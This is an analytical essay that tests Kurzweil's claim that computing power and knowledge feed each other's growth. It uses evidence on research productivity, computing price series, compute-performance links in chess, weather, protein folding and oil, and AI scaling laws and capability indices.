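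Benchmark scores need a choice of scale, since a gain from 50% to 51% may not take as much know-how as one from 98% to 99%. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) suggest using whichever of a score, its logarithm or its exponential should eventually grow exponentially when research effort does. That is reasonable for forecasting, but someone who picks the scale this way can't then present exponential growth as a finding. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) discuss two broader measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR's time horizon is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. They note flaws in both, and researchers dispute how to read the time-horizon data.

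Algorithmic efficiency has the clearest unit. If a new method needs half the training computation to reach the same capability, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.6-fold a year. Other estimates in their survey range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. The estimates differ partly because an improvement can save more computation in large models than in small ones, or help with only some problems, so a single number is an average over these differences. Algorithmic efficiency also leaves out chips, so it covers only part of the know-how in Kurzweil's W.

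These differences are large enough to determine how strongly V appears to depend on knowledge. Kurzweil's 2024 figure for computing power per dollar, a doubling every sixteen months, is a growth rate of 0.52 a year on a logarithmic scale. Publications since 1952 have grown at 0.05 a year on the same scale, so using them as the proxy for knowledge would make the elasticity of V to knowledge about ten. Using algorithmic efficiency, which triples each year (1.10 on that scale), would make it about one half. Neither ratio is an estimate of a causal link, but a forecaster can make the link look much stronger or weaker by choosing a different proxy.

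Economists have had the same problem with total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labour and capital don't explain. Erdil and colleagues compare two estimates of its growth in China from 1978, one of 3.6% a year and the other close to zero. The estimates differ mainly because they use different figures for Chinese output.

Research effort is also hard to measure, because the measure has to cover the work that produced the knowledge being studied. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed and they couldn't construct a matching series for research effort. In chess, a researcher could count only the people who build the leading engines, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field the narrower count often grows much faster, which makes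 each unit of effort look less productive.

### Does growth depend on the level?

One way to avoid the unit problem is to eliminate W. Suppose that V = c1W^a and dW/dt = c2V^b, so that neither link has to be proportional.

- The growth rate of V is a times the growth rate of W, or ac2V^b/W.
- The first link gives W = (V/c1)^(1/a).
- Substituting this for W makes the growth rate of V equal to ac2c1^(1/a) V^(b − 1/a).

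Everything in the last line except the constants is measurable. On a plot of the logarithm of V's growth rate against the logarithm of V, the slope is b − 1/a. If knowledge is measured as, for example, W² instead of W, a and b both change but the slope doesn't. A positive slope means growth speeds up as computing power rises, and a negative slope means it slows down.

Kurzweil's model has a = b = 1, so its slope is zero. Unfortunately, the slope is also zero when there is no loop:

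| Model | Growth rate of V | Effect on dW/dt if an outside subsidy doubles V |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kurzweil: V = c1W, dW/dt = c2V | c1c2 at every level | Doubles |
| Moravec, people only: V = exp(W), dW/dt = 1 | 1 at every level | None |
| Moravec, people and computers: V = exp(W), dW/dt = 1 + V | 1 + V | Rises from 1 + V to 1 + 2V |

The plot can therefore show Moravec's loop but not Kurzweil's. In Moravec's mixed case, the growth rate increases linearly with V, and the intercept is the human contribution. When computers contribute 1% as much as people, growth is only 1% faster than it would be without them. A long period of steady growth therefore doesn't rule out a loop that is still too weak to detect.

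The test also needs a long record. In a simple example, V follows dV/dt = kV^φ and doubles every two years at the start. Yearly growth in ln V varies around its trend with a standard deviation of 0.24, as in Farmer and Lafond's transistor price data, and the test compares average growth in the two halves of the record. With φ = 1.1, the difference after ten years is 0.09 with a standard error of 0.15, too small to detect. After twenty years it is 0.33 with a standard error of 0.11, which is clear enough. A slowdown with φ = 0.9 is much harder to detect, since even eighty years of data give a difference of only 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05.

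Even a clear slope wouldn't show what caused it, because budgets and the number of engineers have risen along with computing power. Cunningham and colleagues therefore define self-sustaining acceleration as a growth rate that rises with the level while outside inputs stay fixed. Sandberg describes a historical test by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the growth rate of world population had been proportional to population. This fits Kremer's model, in which more people produce more inventions and inventions support more people, but other factors also changed over the same period.

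Adding data on research effort helps only if growth has been uneven. Erdil and colleagues use an equation in which the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to I^λ/A^β, where I is research effort and A is the stock of knowledge, so φ is 1 − β. When I and A both grow at steady rates, λ times the growth rate of I must equal β times the growth rate of A, so the data determine only the ratio λ/β. They can't distinguish λ = β = 0.2 from λ = β = 1, although φ is 0.8 in the first case and zero in the second. Estimating λ and β separately takes at least four observations of A, and more if the data are noisy.

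Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of research effort fitted the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). This doesn't show that research is useless, only that these records contain little information. Earlier estimates of the exponent on existing knowledge vary accordingly. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists values from 0.02 to 1.44. Porter and Stern alone estimated values from 0.02 to 1.19, depending on how they modelled spillovers between countries. Their estimates therefore imply anything from almost no help from past knowledge to a finite-time singularity.

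### Computation that changes for outside reasons

The last column of the table suggests a better test, one that can distinguish between two models that fit the same history. Suppose a lasting subsidy doubles the computing power that researchers get for their money. In Kurzweil's model this doubles k, so knowledge that doubled every two years now doubles every year, and in ten years it grows 1,024-fold instead of 32-fold. If people do all the research without help from computers, V doubles once and knowledge grows as before.

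The change in computation has to come from something unrelated to how promising the research is, such as an accident. Otherwise, success may be leading groups to buy more computers, rather than more computers leading to success. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) cites a paper by Stefano Baruffaldi and Fabian Gaessler that used laboratory disasters to study the returns to physical capital in research. The equivalent here would be a fire that destroys one group's computers and spares those of a similar group.

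Export controls look like a much larger experiment. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes how the United States restricted exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. If computation produces knowledge, the controls should have slowed research that depends on computation in China relative to other countries.

But the controls changed other things too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Chinese firms stockpiled chips and found ways to use them through the cloud. It also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which the affected firms spent more on research and filed more patents. Computation may matter little, or the extra spending may have made up for its loss, and patent counts can't separate the two explanations. The data also got worse, because China stopped submitting systems to the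 Top500 list of supercomputers in 2022 and the controls may have made owners more secretive. I would treat this as a promising case for testing the feedback, not as evidence against it.

An experiment could avoid most of these problems. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental computation, though they admit this is expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with double the researchers, the computation, or both would be cheaper still, but this measures what managers believe. Even a good experiment on teams can mislead about a whole field. If ten teams get more computation and all make the same discovery, each team looks more productive, but the field gains only one discovery.

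### Elasticities around the whole loop

When no single experiment covers the whole loop, researchers can estimate its parts separately. Cunningham and colleagues start with algorithmic efficiency. Greater efficiency raises AI capabilities, and more capable AI helps researchers improve efficiency further. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of multiple paths add together.

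Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises a capability index by 2%, and a 1% rise in the index speeds up efficiency improvements by 0.3%. The strength of this loop is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If existing efficiency also affects the pace of improvement directly, with an elasticity of 0.3, the total is 0.9. That is below one, so the percentage growth rate of efficiency falls unless some other input increases.

The scale of the capability index doesn't matter as long as both estimates use the same index over the same range. If the index is squared, efficiency raises it by 4% instead of 2%, but each 1% rise in it speeds up improvements by 0.15% instead of 0.3%, so the product is still 0.6. If one study measures capability by exam questions and another by programming tasks, the scales don't cancel, and the product may be meaningless.

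The growth exponent depends on how we measure the stock that accumulates around the loop. If dW/dt = kW^φ and we measure knowledge as W^m instead, the exponent becomes 1 + (φ − 1)/m. An exponent of 1.1 becomes 1.05 if we square the measure and 1.2 if we take its square root. Both are still above one, so growth is still faster than exponential, but an exponential rescaling can change whether that is true. With U = exp(W), the plain exponential dW/dt = kW becomes dU/dt = kU ln U, which is faster than exponential. The loop should therefore start and end with something that has its own unit, such as calculations per second per dollar or the computation needed to reach a fixed capability.

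### What a convincing test must report

- The measure of knowledge, chosen without reference to computing power, and whether another reasonable measure gives the same answer.
- Why computation changed, and why the change had nothing to do with the prospects of the research.
- What happened to researchers, spending and other inputs over the same period.
- How long the researchers waited for new knowledge to appear, and the range of computing power they covered.
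- The exponent or total loop elasticity, with an uncertainty range that shows whether it excludes one.
- How well a model without feedback fits the same data.

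## Testing whether computation produces knowledge in proportion

If Kurzweil's equation dW/dt = c2V is right, ten times the computing power should produce new knowledge ten times as fast, and if computing power grows by half each year, the yearly additions to knowledge should too. Testing this for knowledge as a whole is probably hopeless because the available measures disagree so much. But researchers in a few fields have recorded both the computing power they used and the results they got from it.

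### Five fields that depend on computing

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected such records for chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field they fitted a straight line:

performance = a + b log10(V)

Here b is the gain that goes with a tenfold rise in computing power. The data vary a lot in quality:

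- **Chess:** programs from 1957 to 2019, with their Elo ratings (a scale based on results against other players) and the number of positions they examined per second.
- **Go:** programs since 1990, also with Elo ratings. Few earlier programs have usable computing figures.
- **Weather:** the average error of temperature forecasts by NOAA, the US weather agency, and the capacity of its supercomputers.
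- **Protein folding:** scores out of 100 for predicting a protein's shape at CASP, a regular contest. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers and could extract computing figures for only five systems.
- **Oil:** the success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells, after removing the time trend. They had planned to cover four companies, but ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points and Chevron's figures looked unreliable.

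| Field | Observations | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained (R²) | Same gain, estimated from changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 93 |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 209 |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 0.21 |
| Weather, 7 days ahead | 18 | 0.30°F less error | 73% | 0.17 (not significant) |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% | 7.5 |
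| Oil exploration | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% | 22 |

Weather forecasting gives the clearest example of how a tenfold rise in computing power affects accuracy. The fitted line for forecasts three days ahead is error = 5.00 − 0.33 log10(V), with the error in °F and V in gigaflops (billions of calculations per second). The line gives an error of 5.0°F at one gigaflops, 4.67°F at ten, 3.02°F at a million, which is close to the 3.0°F that NOAA achieved in 2017, and 2.69°F at ten million. Each tenfold rise reduces the error by about a third of a degree, but going from one gigaflops to ten takes nine more gigaflops, while going from a million to ten million takes nine million more. Forecasters would like a model with a one-kilometre grid, which would take about 2,000 times the computing power. If the line holds that far, the extra power would reduce the error by about 1.1°F.

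NOAA's computing power grew by about 51% a year between 1972 and 2017, or more than a hundred-million-fold in total, while the error in three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F to 3.0°F. The fitted line implies a steady improvement of about 0.06°F a year. If the yearly improvement had grown in proportion to computing power, half of the total gain since 1972 would have come in the last 20 months of that period.

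Returns are this low in some of these fields because each further improvement multiplies the computation required. A chess program that considers ten moves at each turn has to evaluate 10,000 positions to look four turns ahead and a million to look six turns ahead, so the computation grows exponentially with depth. It grows more slowly in weather models, where doubling the resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computation, so a tenfold increase makes the grid about 2.2 times finer.

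### How much of the improvement came from computing

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power explains between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these fields. Those figures are the R² values in the table, which measure how closely the data follow the fitted line. They don't show how much performance would have improved if computing power alone had grown. Anything else that rose steadily over the same decades would also fit well. NOAA's computing power tracked the year so closely (R² of 0.98) that the year alone would predict forecast errors almost as accurately. Thompson and colleagues partly accept this, saying that computing's share implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it.

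They also give reasons to think the relationship is causal. NOAA tests whether a faster machine would help by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours. Owners have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these systems, which they would probably not have done if computing made no difference. These are good reasons to believe computing helps, but we can't tell from either whether the slopes are the right size.

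The last column of the table gives a tougher test, which removes any shared trend by comparing changes in performance with changes in computing power from one observation to the next. In chess, the gain drops by more than half, and changes in computing power explain only 3% of the variation in changes in performance. In weather, only the three-day result remains statistically significant. The results for Go and protein folding hold up well, though protein folding has only four changes between five systems, too few to be strong evidence. The test may be too strict, because programmers can take years to make full use of new hardware.

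A better test for protein folding appears only in the appendix. The Rosetta@home group ran the same prediction method with more and more computing power, changing nothing else. Thompson and colleagues describe the gains from each tenfold rise as 3% to 8%, but the coefficients in their table are 0.003 to 0.008 on what appears to be a scale from zero to one, which would be 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. For the hardest proteins, the gain was 0.3 points, compared with 6.7 points across different systems on the same kind of problem. Most of the 6.7 points therefore probably came from better methods, including DeepMind's two AlphaFold systems, which happened to use more computation. Computing power still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the Rosetta tests, which shows that a very small effect can have a high R².

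The oil result is the least convincing. Thompson and colleagues estimate that BP's success rate rises by 43 percentage points with each tenfold increase in computing power and falls by 14 points a year as the easy sites run out. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. Taken literally, these estimates imply that computing raised the success rate by 228 points and depletion lowered it by 294. Computing power and time rose together so closely that the regression can't separate their effects reliably, and large errors in the two estimates could mostly cancel.

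### Does performance really grow with the logarithm?

Thompson and colleagues say that linear improvement in performance required exponential growth in computing power. They also tried a power law, in which performance is proportional to V^γ, and got values of γ between 0.02 and 0.11. With γ at 0.05, ten times the computing power improves performance by 12%. Over the available range, this curve looks much like a logarithmic one, and both are far from proportional.

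For chess and Go, though, the result depends on the scale used to measure performance. Elo is logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, counting a draw as half a win. Ten times the computing power adds 242 points to a chess program's rating, which multiplies the odds by about four, so the program should score about 80% against the version with less power. Measured by odds, performance grows as V^0.6, which is much closer to proportional but still below it. The power-law exponent of 0.05 for Elo means little, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would change the exponent without changing the result of any game. Forecast error measured in degrees doesn't have this problem, so weather is the stronger evidence for low returns.

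Researchers in these fields haven't measured exactly what dW/dt = c2V describes. In Kurzweil's model, knowledge remains once somebody has discovered it, whereas NOAA's forecasts would get worse the same day if it switched off its supercomputer. Thompson and colleagues considered an equation for the production of ideas, but chose one for ordinary output because they had measured each system's performance, not its performance per unit of input. Their results are therefore evidence about the returns to using computers, and only indirectly about the returns to research with computers.

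### Rescher's law

Rescher's law, which the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed in the 1970s, deals with research itself. With F for the total number of first-rate findings and I for all the investment so far, the law is:

F = a ln(I) + constant

The rate of discovery is dF/dt = a(dI/dt)/I. A steady budget therefore produces fewer first-rate findings each year, and only exponential growth in investment keeps the rate constant.

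The evidence for the law is mostly that the number of scientists and the money they spend have grown exponentially, while major discoveries seem to have arrived at a fairly steady rate. Sandberg states the law in his review but gives no data for it. It is hard to decide which findings are first-rate. Prizes are a poor guide, since a committee that gives a fixed number each year will produce a steady rate whatever scientists discover. Experts may also undervalue recent work because its importance isn't clear yet, which would make progress look slower than it is.

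A more basic problem is that the definition of "first-rate" can produce the logarithm by itself. Suppose researchers make findings in proportion to their investment, the quality of each finding is random, and people call a finding first-rate only if it beats everything before it. The expected number of such records after n findings is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n, which is close to ln(n) + 0.58, or about 7.5 records in the first thousand findings and 14.4 in the first million. First-rate findings therefore follow Rescher's law even though research hasn't become any harder.

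For the feedback model, the quality of the best available design usually matters more than the number of designs tried. If a computer tests candidate chip designs at random, doubling its speed doubles the number of tests but not the number of record-breaking designs it finds. Rescher's law could therefore be right about the knowledge that improves computers, even if research as a whole produces findings in proportion to investment.

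### Training computation and AI capability

AI has better data on this than most fields, because developers can train the same kind of model with different amounts of computation. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of a language model (its average error when predicting the next piece of text) fell as a power of training computation, C:

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation reduced the loss by about 11%. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind separated the effects of model size and data:

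loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and A and B are fitted constants. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Computation, C, is roughly proportional to N times D. When C is divided optimally between N and D, the part of the loss above E falls as C^(−0.15), or by 30% for each tenfold rise in computation. Cunningham and colleagues still treat this as the basic model, though they note that AI companies have published little about how returns scale in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards.

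A lower loss isn't a direct measure of what a model can do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that the score is an S-shaped function of the gap between them. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using any information about computation or release dates. When they then plotted capability against the logarithm of training computation, the relationship looked roughly linear:

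capability = k ln(C) + b

In this equation, k is the return to computation and b rises as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, whose members share the same algorithms and data, and found an average of 0.168. On their scale GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so closing that gap with computation alone would take about 500 times as much. This figure is very uncertain, because each family has only four models and the estimates of k ranged from 0.12, which would require about 6,300 times the computation, to 0.20, which would require about 190 times.

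The published ECI uses larger numbers. Cunningham and colleagues put its slope at about 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of computation, or about 4.5 points per doubling and 15 per tenfold rise. For comparison, they report a gap of 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8.

The ECI slope of 6.5 is probably too high as an estimate of the effect of computation alone. Cunningham and colleagues got it by comparing models in general, and newer models tend to have both more computation and better algorithms, so the slope includes some of the effect of the algorithms. Ho and colleagues found the same bias on their own scale, where comparing all models gave a slope of 0.22 instead of 0.168. If the ECI slope is too high by the same proportion, the corrected figure is about 5, or between 11 and 12 points per tenfold rise in computation.

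Ho and colleagues also estimate that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and that about 0.3 of this would have happened with training computation held fixed. Growth in computation would then account for the rest, a little under half. But their estimates of the gain with computation fixed run from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so computation's share could range from a tenth to four fifths. These estimates assume that better algorithms help small and large models equally.

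Returns to computation in AI are logarithmic on the ECI scale, but that scale comes from the S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues chose. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI, which turns the slope of 6.5 into an elasticity, so 1% more computation gives 6.5% more capability. With this definition, the returns look far more than proportional, although the models are the same.

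METR's time horizon is measured in a more natural unit, the time skilled humans need for a task. Ho and colleagues found that it rises roughly as the exponential of 3.69 times their capability score, with an R² of 0.85. Multiplying 3.69 by the slope of 0.168 gives an elasticity of 0.62, so ten times the training computation should lengthen the tasks a model can do about fourfold. Slopes of 0.12 and 0.20 would give elasticities of 0.44 and 0.74. This combines two rough estimates, but it suggests returns that are less than proportional and well above logarithmic. The elasticity relates training computation to what a finished model can do, and doesn't measure how fast the model then makes discoveries.

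### Facts stored in a model

The best evidence for a linear link comes from studies of how much knowledge a language model can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) trained models of many sizes on invented biographies and measured how many facts each model had stored. The number of stored facts grew in proportion to the size of the model. Capacity was close to two bits per parameter when the model had seen each fact about 1,000 times during training, and about one bit per parameter when it had seen each fact 100 times.

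The number of facts a language model stores grows with the square root of training computation rather than in proportion to it, so ten times the computation yields only about 3.2 times as many facts. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text. A model with ten times the parameters can store ten times as many facts, but it needs ten times as much text for each fact to appear equally often, so training it takes 100 times the computation.

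The larger objection is that stored facts aren't new knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li had written every fact into the training text before the models learned it, and training a second identical model would double the number of stored copies without adding anything to W. A model with a good memory may well help a researcher make discoveries, but memory tests can't show how much it helps, which is what c2 is supposed to measure.

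### What logarithmic returns do to the loop

Suppose Rescher's law holds for the knowledge that improves computers. Let J be all the computation used for research so far, relative to the starting amount, and suppose that each tenfold rise in J adds one unit to knowledge. Knowledge again starts at W = 1 and initially grows at 35% a year, as in the earlier examples:

- Knowledge is W = 1 + log10(J).
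- J grows as computers run, so dJ/dt = 0.8V. The factor of 0.8 per year gives the right starting growth rate when V starts at one.
- It follows that dW/dt = 0.35V/J. In place of a constant c2, there is now a multiplier that falls as computation accumulates.

With Kurzweil's other equation, V = W in these units, growth almost stops. Knowledge reaches 2.7 in year 30, compared with 32,768 in his model, and takes about 130 million years to reach 10.

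The outcome changes completely if each unit of knowledge multiplies computing power, as Moravec assumed. Suppose one unit multiplies V by 10^s. Since W − 1 is log10(J), this gives V = J^s, and therefore dJ/dt = 0.8J^s. This is the general growth equation again, with s as the exponent φ:

| Effect of one more unit of knowledge on V | Knowledge in year 30 | Computing power in year 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
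| Adds one unit | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Multiplies it by 3.2 (s = 0.5) | 3.2 | 13 |
| Multiplies it by 10 (s = 1) | 11.4 | 25 billion |
| Multiplies it by 100 (s = 2) | infinite after 15 months | infinite after 15 months |

When s = 1, knowledge grows linearly and computing power grows exponentially. Moravec's model without any help from computers gives the same pair of curves, so a steady exponential trend in V fits both that model and this loop. When s > 1, the loop reaches a finite-time singularity despite the logarithmic returns.

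Rescher's law applies the logarithm to accumulated computation. If the speed of research instead depends on the logarithm of the computing power available at the time, the returns are much better. For example, the equation dW/dt = 0.35(1 + ln V) starts at the same speed. With V = W, knowledge reaches about 37 in year 30. With V = exp(W − 1), the right-hand side becomes 0.35W, so knowledge follows Kurzweil's exponential curve exactly and computing power grows as a double exponential.

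The weather data fit the version with accumulated computation better than the version in which the yearly gain grows with the logarithm of current computing power. When computing power grows exponentially, the accumulated total grows at almost the same rate, so Rescher's law predicts steady yearly gains, and NOAA's gains were roughly steady. The other version predicts that forecasts would have improved faster and faster. But the data also fit the simpler explanation that accuracy depends only on the current machine. In that case, combining W = 1 + log10(V) with V = W produces no growth from a starting level of one.

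## Testing whether knowledge produces computing power in proportion

In Kurzweil's other equation, V = c1W, computing power (V) equals knowledge (W) multiplied by a constant, c1. V is much easier to measure than W, and economists have traced it back to the nineteenth century. Their price series show whether V has grown steadily, but testing whether c1 is constant also requires a measure of the research behind that growth.

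### A century and a half of prices

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) collects prices and speeds for 253 devices, from early calculating machines to the personal computers of 2006. Its unit of computer power is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. The inflation-adjusted cost of a given amount of computer power fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

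Nordhaus then fitted a line to the logarithm of cost and let its slope change every ten years from 1945. The last column below gives the doubling time at the middle of each period, calculated from the curve Kurzweil fitted to his own data.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost (natural logarithm) | Doubling time of V | Kurzweil's curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 1945 | 0.006 | over a century | about 3 years |
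| 1945–55 | 0.451 | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–65 | 0.425 | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–75 | 0.363 | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–85 | 0.216 | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–95 | 0.743 | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| After 1995 | 0.608 | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Growth was faster at the end than at the beginning, as Kurzweil claims, but it didn't speed up smoothly. It jumped around 1944, slowed for three decades, jumped again in the mid-1980s and then slowed a little. Only the two jumps are clearly significant. The slowdown after 1975 is borderline, and Nordhaus could not determine its timing or cause.

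The biggest disagreement is about the years before 1945, when Kurzweil has V doubling every three years and Nordhaus finds almost no progress. Nordhaus counts running costs as well as purchase prices, which may explain part of the gap. His early data are also limited, with prices and speeds he considers reasonably reliable for only 12 of the 32 technologies from before 1940.

The later figures depend on the benchmark. Between 1992 and 2002, the natural logarithm of performance per dollar rose by 0.62 a year on Nordhaus's own measure and by 0.52 on WorldBench, a test of everyday computing on PCs. Over ten years, that difference compounds to a factor of 2.7. Nordhaus also checked for drift over the whole period by having a Dell PC do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The PC was 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the 410 billion in his chained index.

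### Faster than exponential?

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the exponential more formally. They took six series on data storage, data transmission and calculation speed, three of them per dollar, and kept only the record-breaking machines. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century. To each they fitted a family of curves in which y is performance and λ sets the shape:

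y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

This is the solution of the general growth equation with λ in place of 1 − φ, so φ = 1 − λ.

In all six series, λ was significantly below zero, so φ was above one. Nagy and colleagues allowed for the tendency of good years to follow good years, which ordinary regression ignores, so the rejection of a plain exponential is fairly solid.

They could not tell what should replace it. Besides this curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date, they tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a broken exponential, which joins two exponentials at a break. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the broken exponential did best in five of the six cases and the double exponential came third overall, but the differences were too small to matter. The singularity dates were too uncertain to be useful.

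A φ above one does not prove feedback, since an appendix to the paper derives the same family of curves without it. Its assumptions are that an innovation needs many separate steps and arrives when the last one is finished, and that cost depends only on the probability that the innovation has arrived by a given date. Growth can then be exponential, slower than exponential or faster than exponential, depending on how the finishing dates are distributed. The data also come from a database published in 2006, so they stop just as the next slowdown starts.

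### The slowdown after 2005

Coyle and Hampton extended Nordhaus's work to 2022 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023). For CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, they matched release prices to scores on SPEC, an industry benchmark built from real applications. Some SPEC scores measure how fast a machine finishes one task, and others measure how many tasks it finishes in a given time. For GPUs, originally graphics chips but now used for most AI calculations, they used Epoch AI's data on single-precision (32-bit) performance per dollar.

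They print their rates as percentages, but these are base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100. Their 1.4% a year for CPUs after 2015 therefore means that costs fell by 3.2% a year, and their 8.1% for GPUs means 17%. Converted to doubling times for V, the estimates are:

| | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CPU, whole numbers, many tasks | 1.2 years | 2.8 years | 5.9 years |
| CPU, whole numbers, one task | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 12.5 years (not significant) |
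| CPU, decimals, many tasks | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 7.2 years |
| CPU, decimals, one task | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | V halves every 5 years |
| GPU, 32-bit | | 2.1 years (from 2006) | 3.7 years |

Coyle and Hampton emphasise that computing kept getting cheaper and date the slowdown to the mid-2010s, but their CPU estimates show it starting earlier. On average, the doubling time rose from a year and a half before 2005 to more than three years in the following decade. They chose 2005 as a break year for an engineering reason and 2015 to space the breaks evenly, so the exact timing means little, but the doubling time rose in every row of the table.

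The engineering reason is an example of c1 changing. Until about 2004, engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip without using more power, because smaller transistors needed proportionally less of it. This relationship, called Dennard scaling, then stopped holding. Chips became too hot to run at higher clock speeds, so designers added processor cores instead, which helps only with work that can be split up. Engineers kept learning how to make smaller transistors, but each doubling of density increased speed by less than before.

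The fourth row of the table contradicts a constant c1 even more directly. For single tasks with decimals, the computing power that a dollar bought fell by about 60% between 2015 and 2022. Kurzweil's W is cumulative and can't have fallen, so c1 must have dropped by at least that much for this kind of work. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users pushed prices up, and that the pandemic then disrupted supply. Neither has much to do with knowledge, but V depends on prices, so c1 also reflects conditions in the chip market.

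### How many researchers Moore's law takes

The best-known study of the research behind these trends is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They split progress into two factors:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

For Moore's law, the growth rate is that of the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years, or grew 35% a year on a logarithmic scale, for nearly half a century. Effort is the research spending of chip companies and their equipment suppliers, divided by the wages of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, so that rising salaries aren't counted as rising effort.

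The number of researchers needed to keep transistor density doubling every two years rose more than 18-fold from the early 1970s, or by about 6.8% a year. Since density didn't grow any faster, research productivity must have fallen at the same rate.

The value of φ follows from the equation Erdil and colleagues use, in which the growth rate is proportional to I^λ/A^β, where I is research effort and A is the stock of knowledge. Here λ is the return to extra effort, not the shape of a curve.

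- Measure A by chip density. Its growth rate stayed at 0.35, so the rise in I^λ must have cancelled the rise in A^β.
- That requires λ × 0.068 = β × 0.35.
- If twice as many researchers produce twice as much (λ = 1), β is 0.19.
- φ is 1 − β, or about 0.81.

If the industry had kept its research effort at the level of the early 1970s, then with φ = 0.81, density would have grown about 1,100-fold over 43 years rather than the actual increase of about 3.4-million-fold. By the end, it would have been doubling every eight years instead of every two.

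The estimate of 0.19 already includes any help from computers. Chip designers used far better computers in 2014 than in 1971, and if those made them more productive, the benefit offset some of the rise in difficulty and is part of the growth that Bloom and colleagues observed. So the feedback loop in Kurzweil's basic model, which should keep growth exponential without growth in outside effort, was too weak to do so in the industry that makes computers.

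The result also fits poorly with his extended model, in which the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the resources, N. An 18-fold rise in research should have raised the growth rate of density 18-fold, to more than 600% a year. It stayed at 35%, so the product of the constants must have fallen by a factor of 18.

The same figures allow a rough test of V = c1W that doesn't use computing power to define knowledge. Here W is the total research effort so far. If effort has grown by 6.8% a year for long enough, the total grows at that rate too. Density grew about five times as fast, so it rose roughly with the fifth power of W. On this measure, Kurzweil was right to call his linear link conservative. Moravec's link, V = exp(W), is too steep, because it would make the growth rate of V proportional to the number of researchers, and that rate would have risen 18-fold. Because W counts only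 people, the test also attributes any help from computers to innovation.

### How firm is the estimate of φ?

Critics can fairly question the choice of units. In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define an idea as whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage. They admit that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. If an idea were instead a fixed number of extra transistors, researchers would have become vastly more productive. But the percentage definition is the right one for testing a forecast of exponential growth.

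Economists who defended models with constant research productivity raised a more substantial objection. They argued, much as Kurzweil does about paradigms, that progress may get harder within each product while people keep inventing new products, so research as a whole doesn't get less productive. Bloom and colleagues reply with figures for the whole US economy, which include new products. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen by a factor of 23 and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. This answers the economists fairly well, but it doesn't fully answer Kurzweil, because his claim is about computing and chip density covers only one of his five paradigms.

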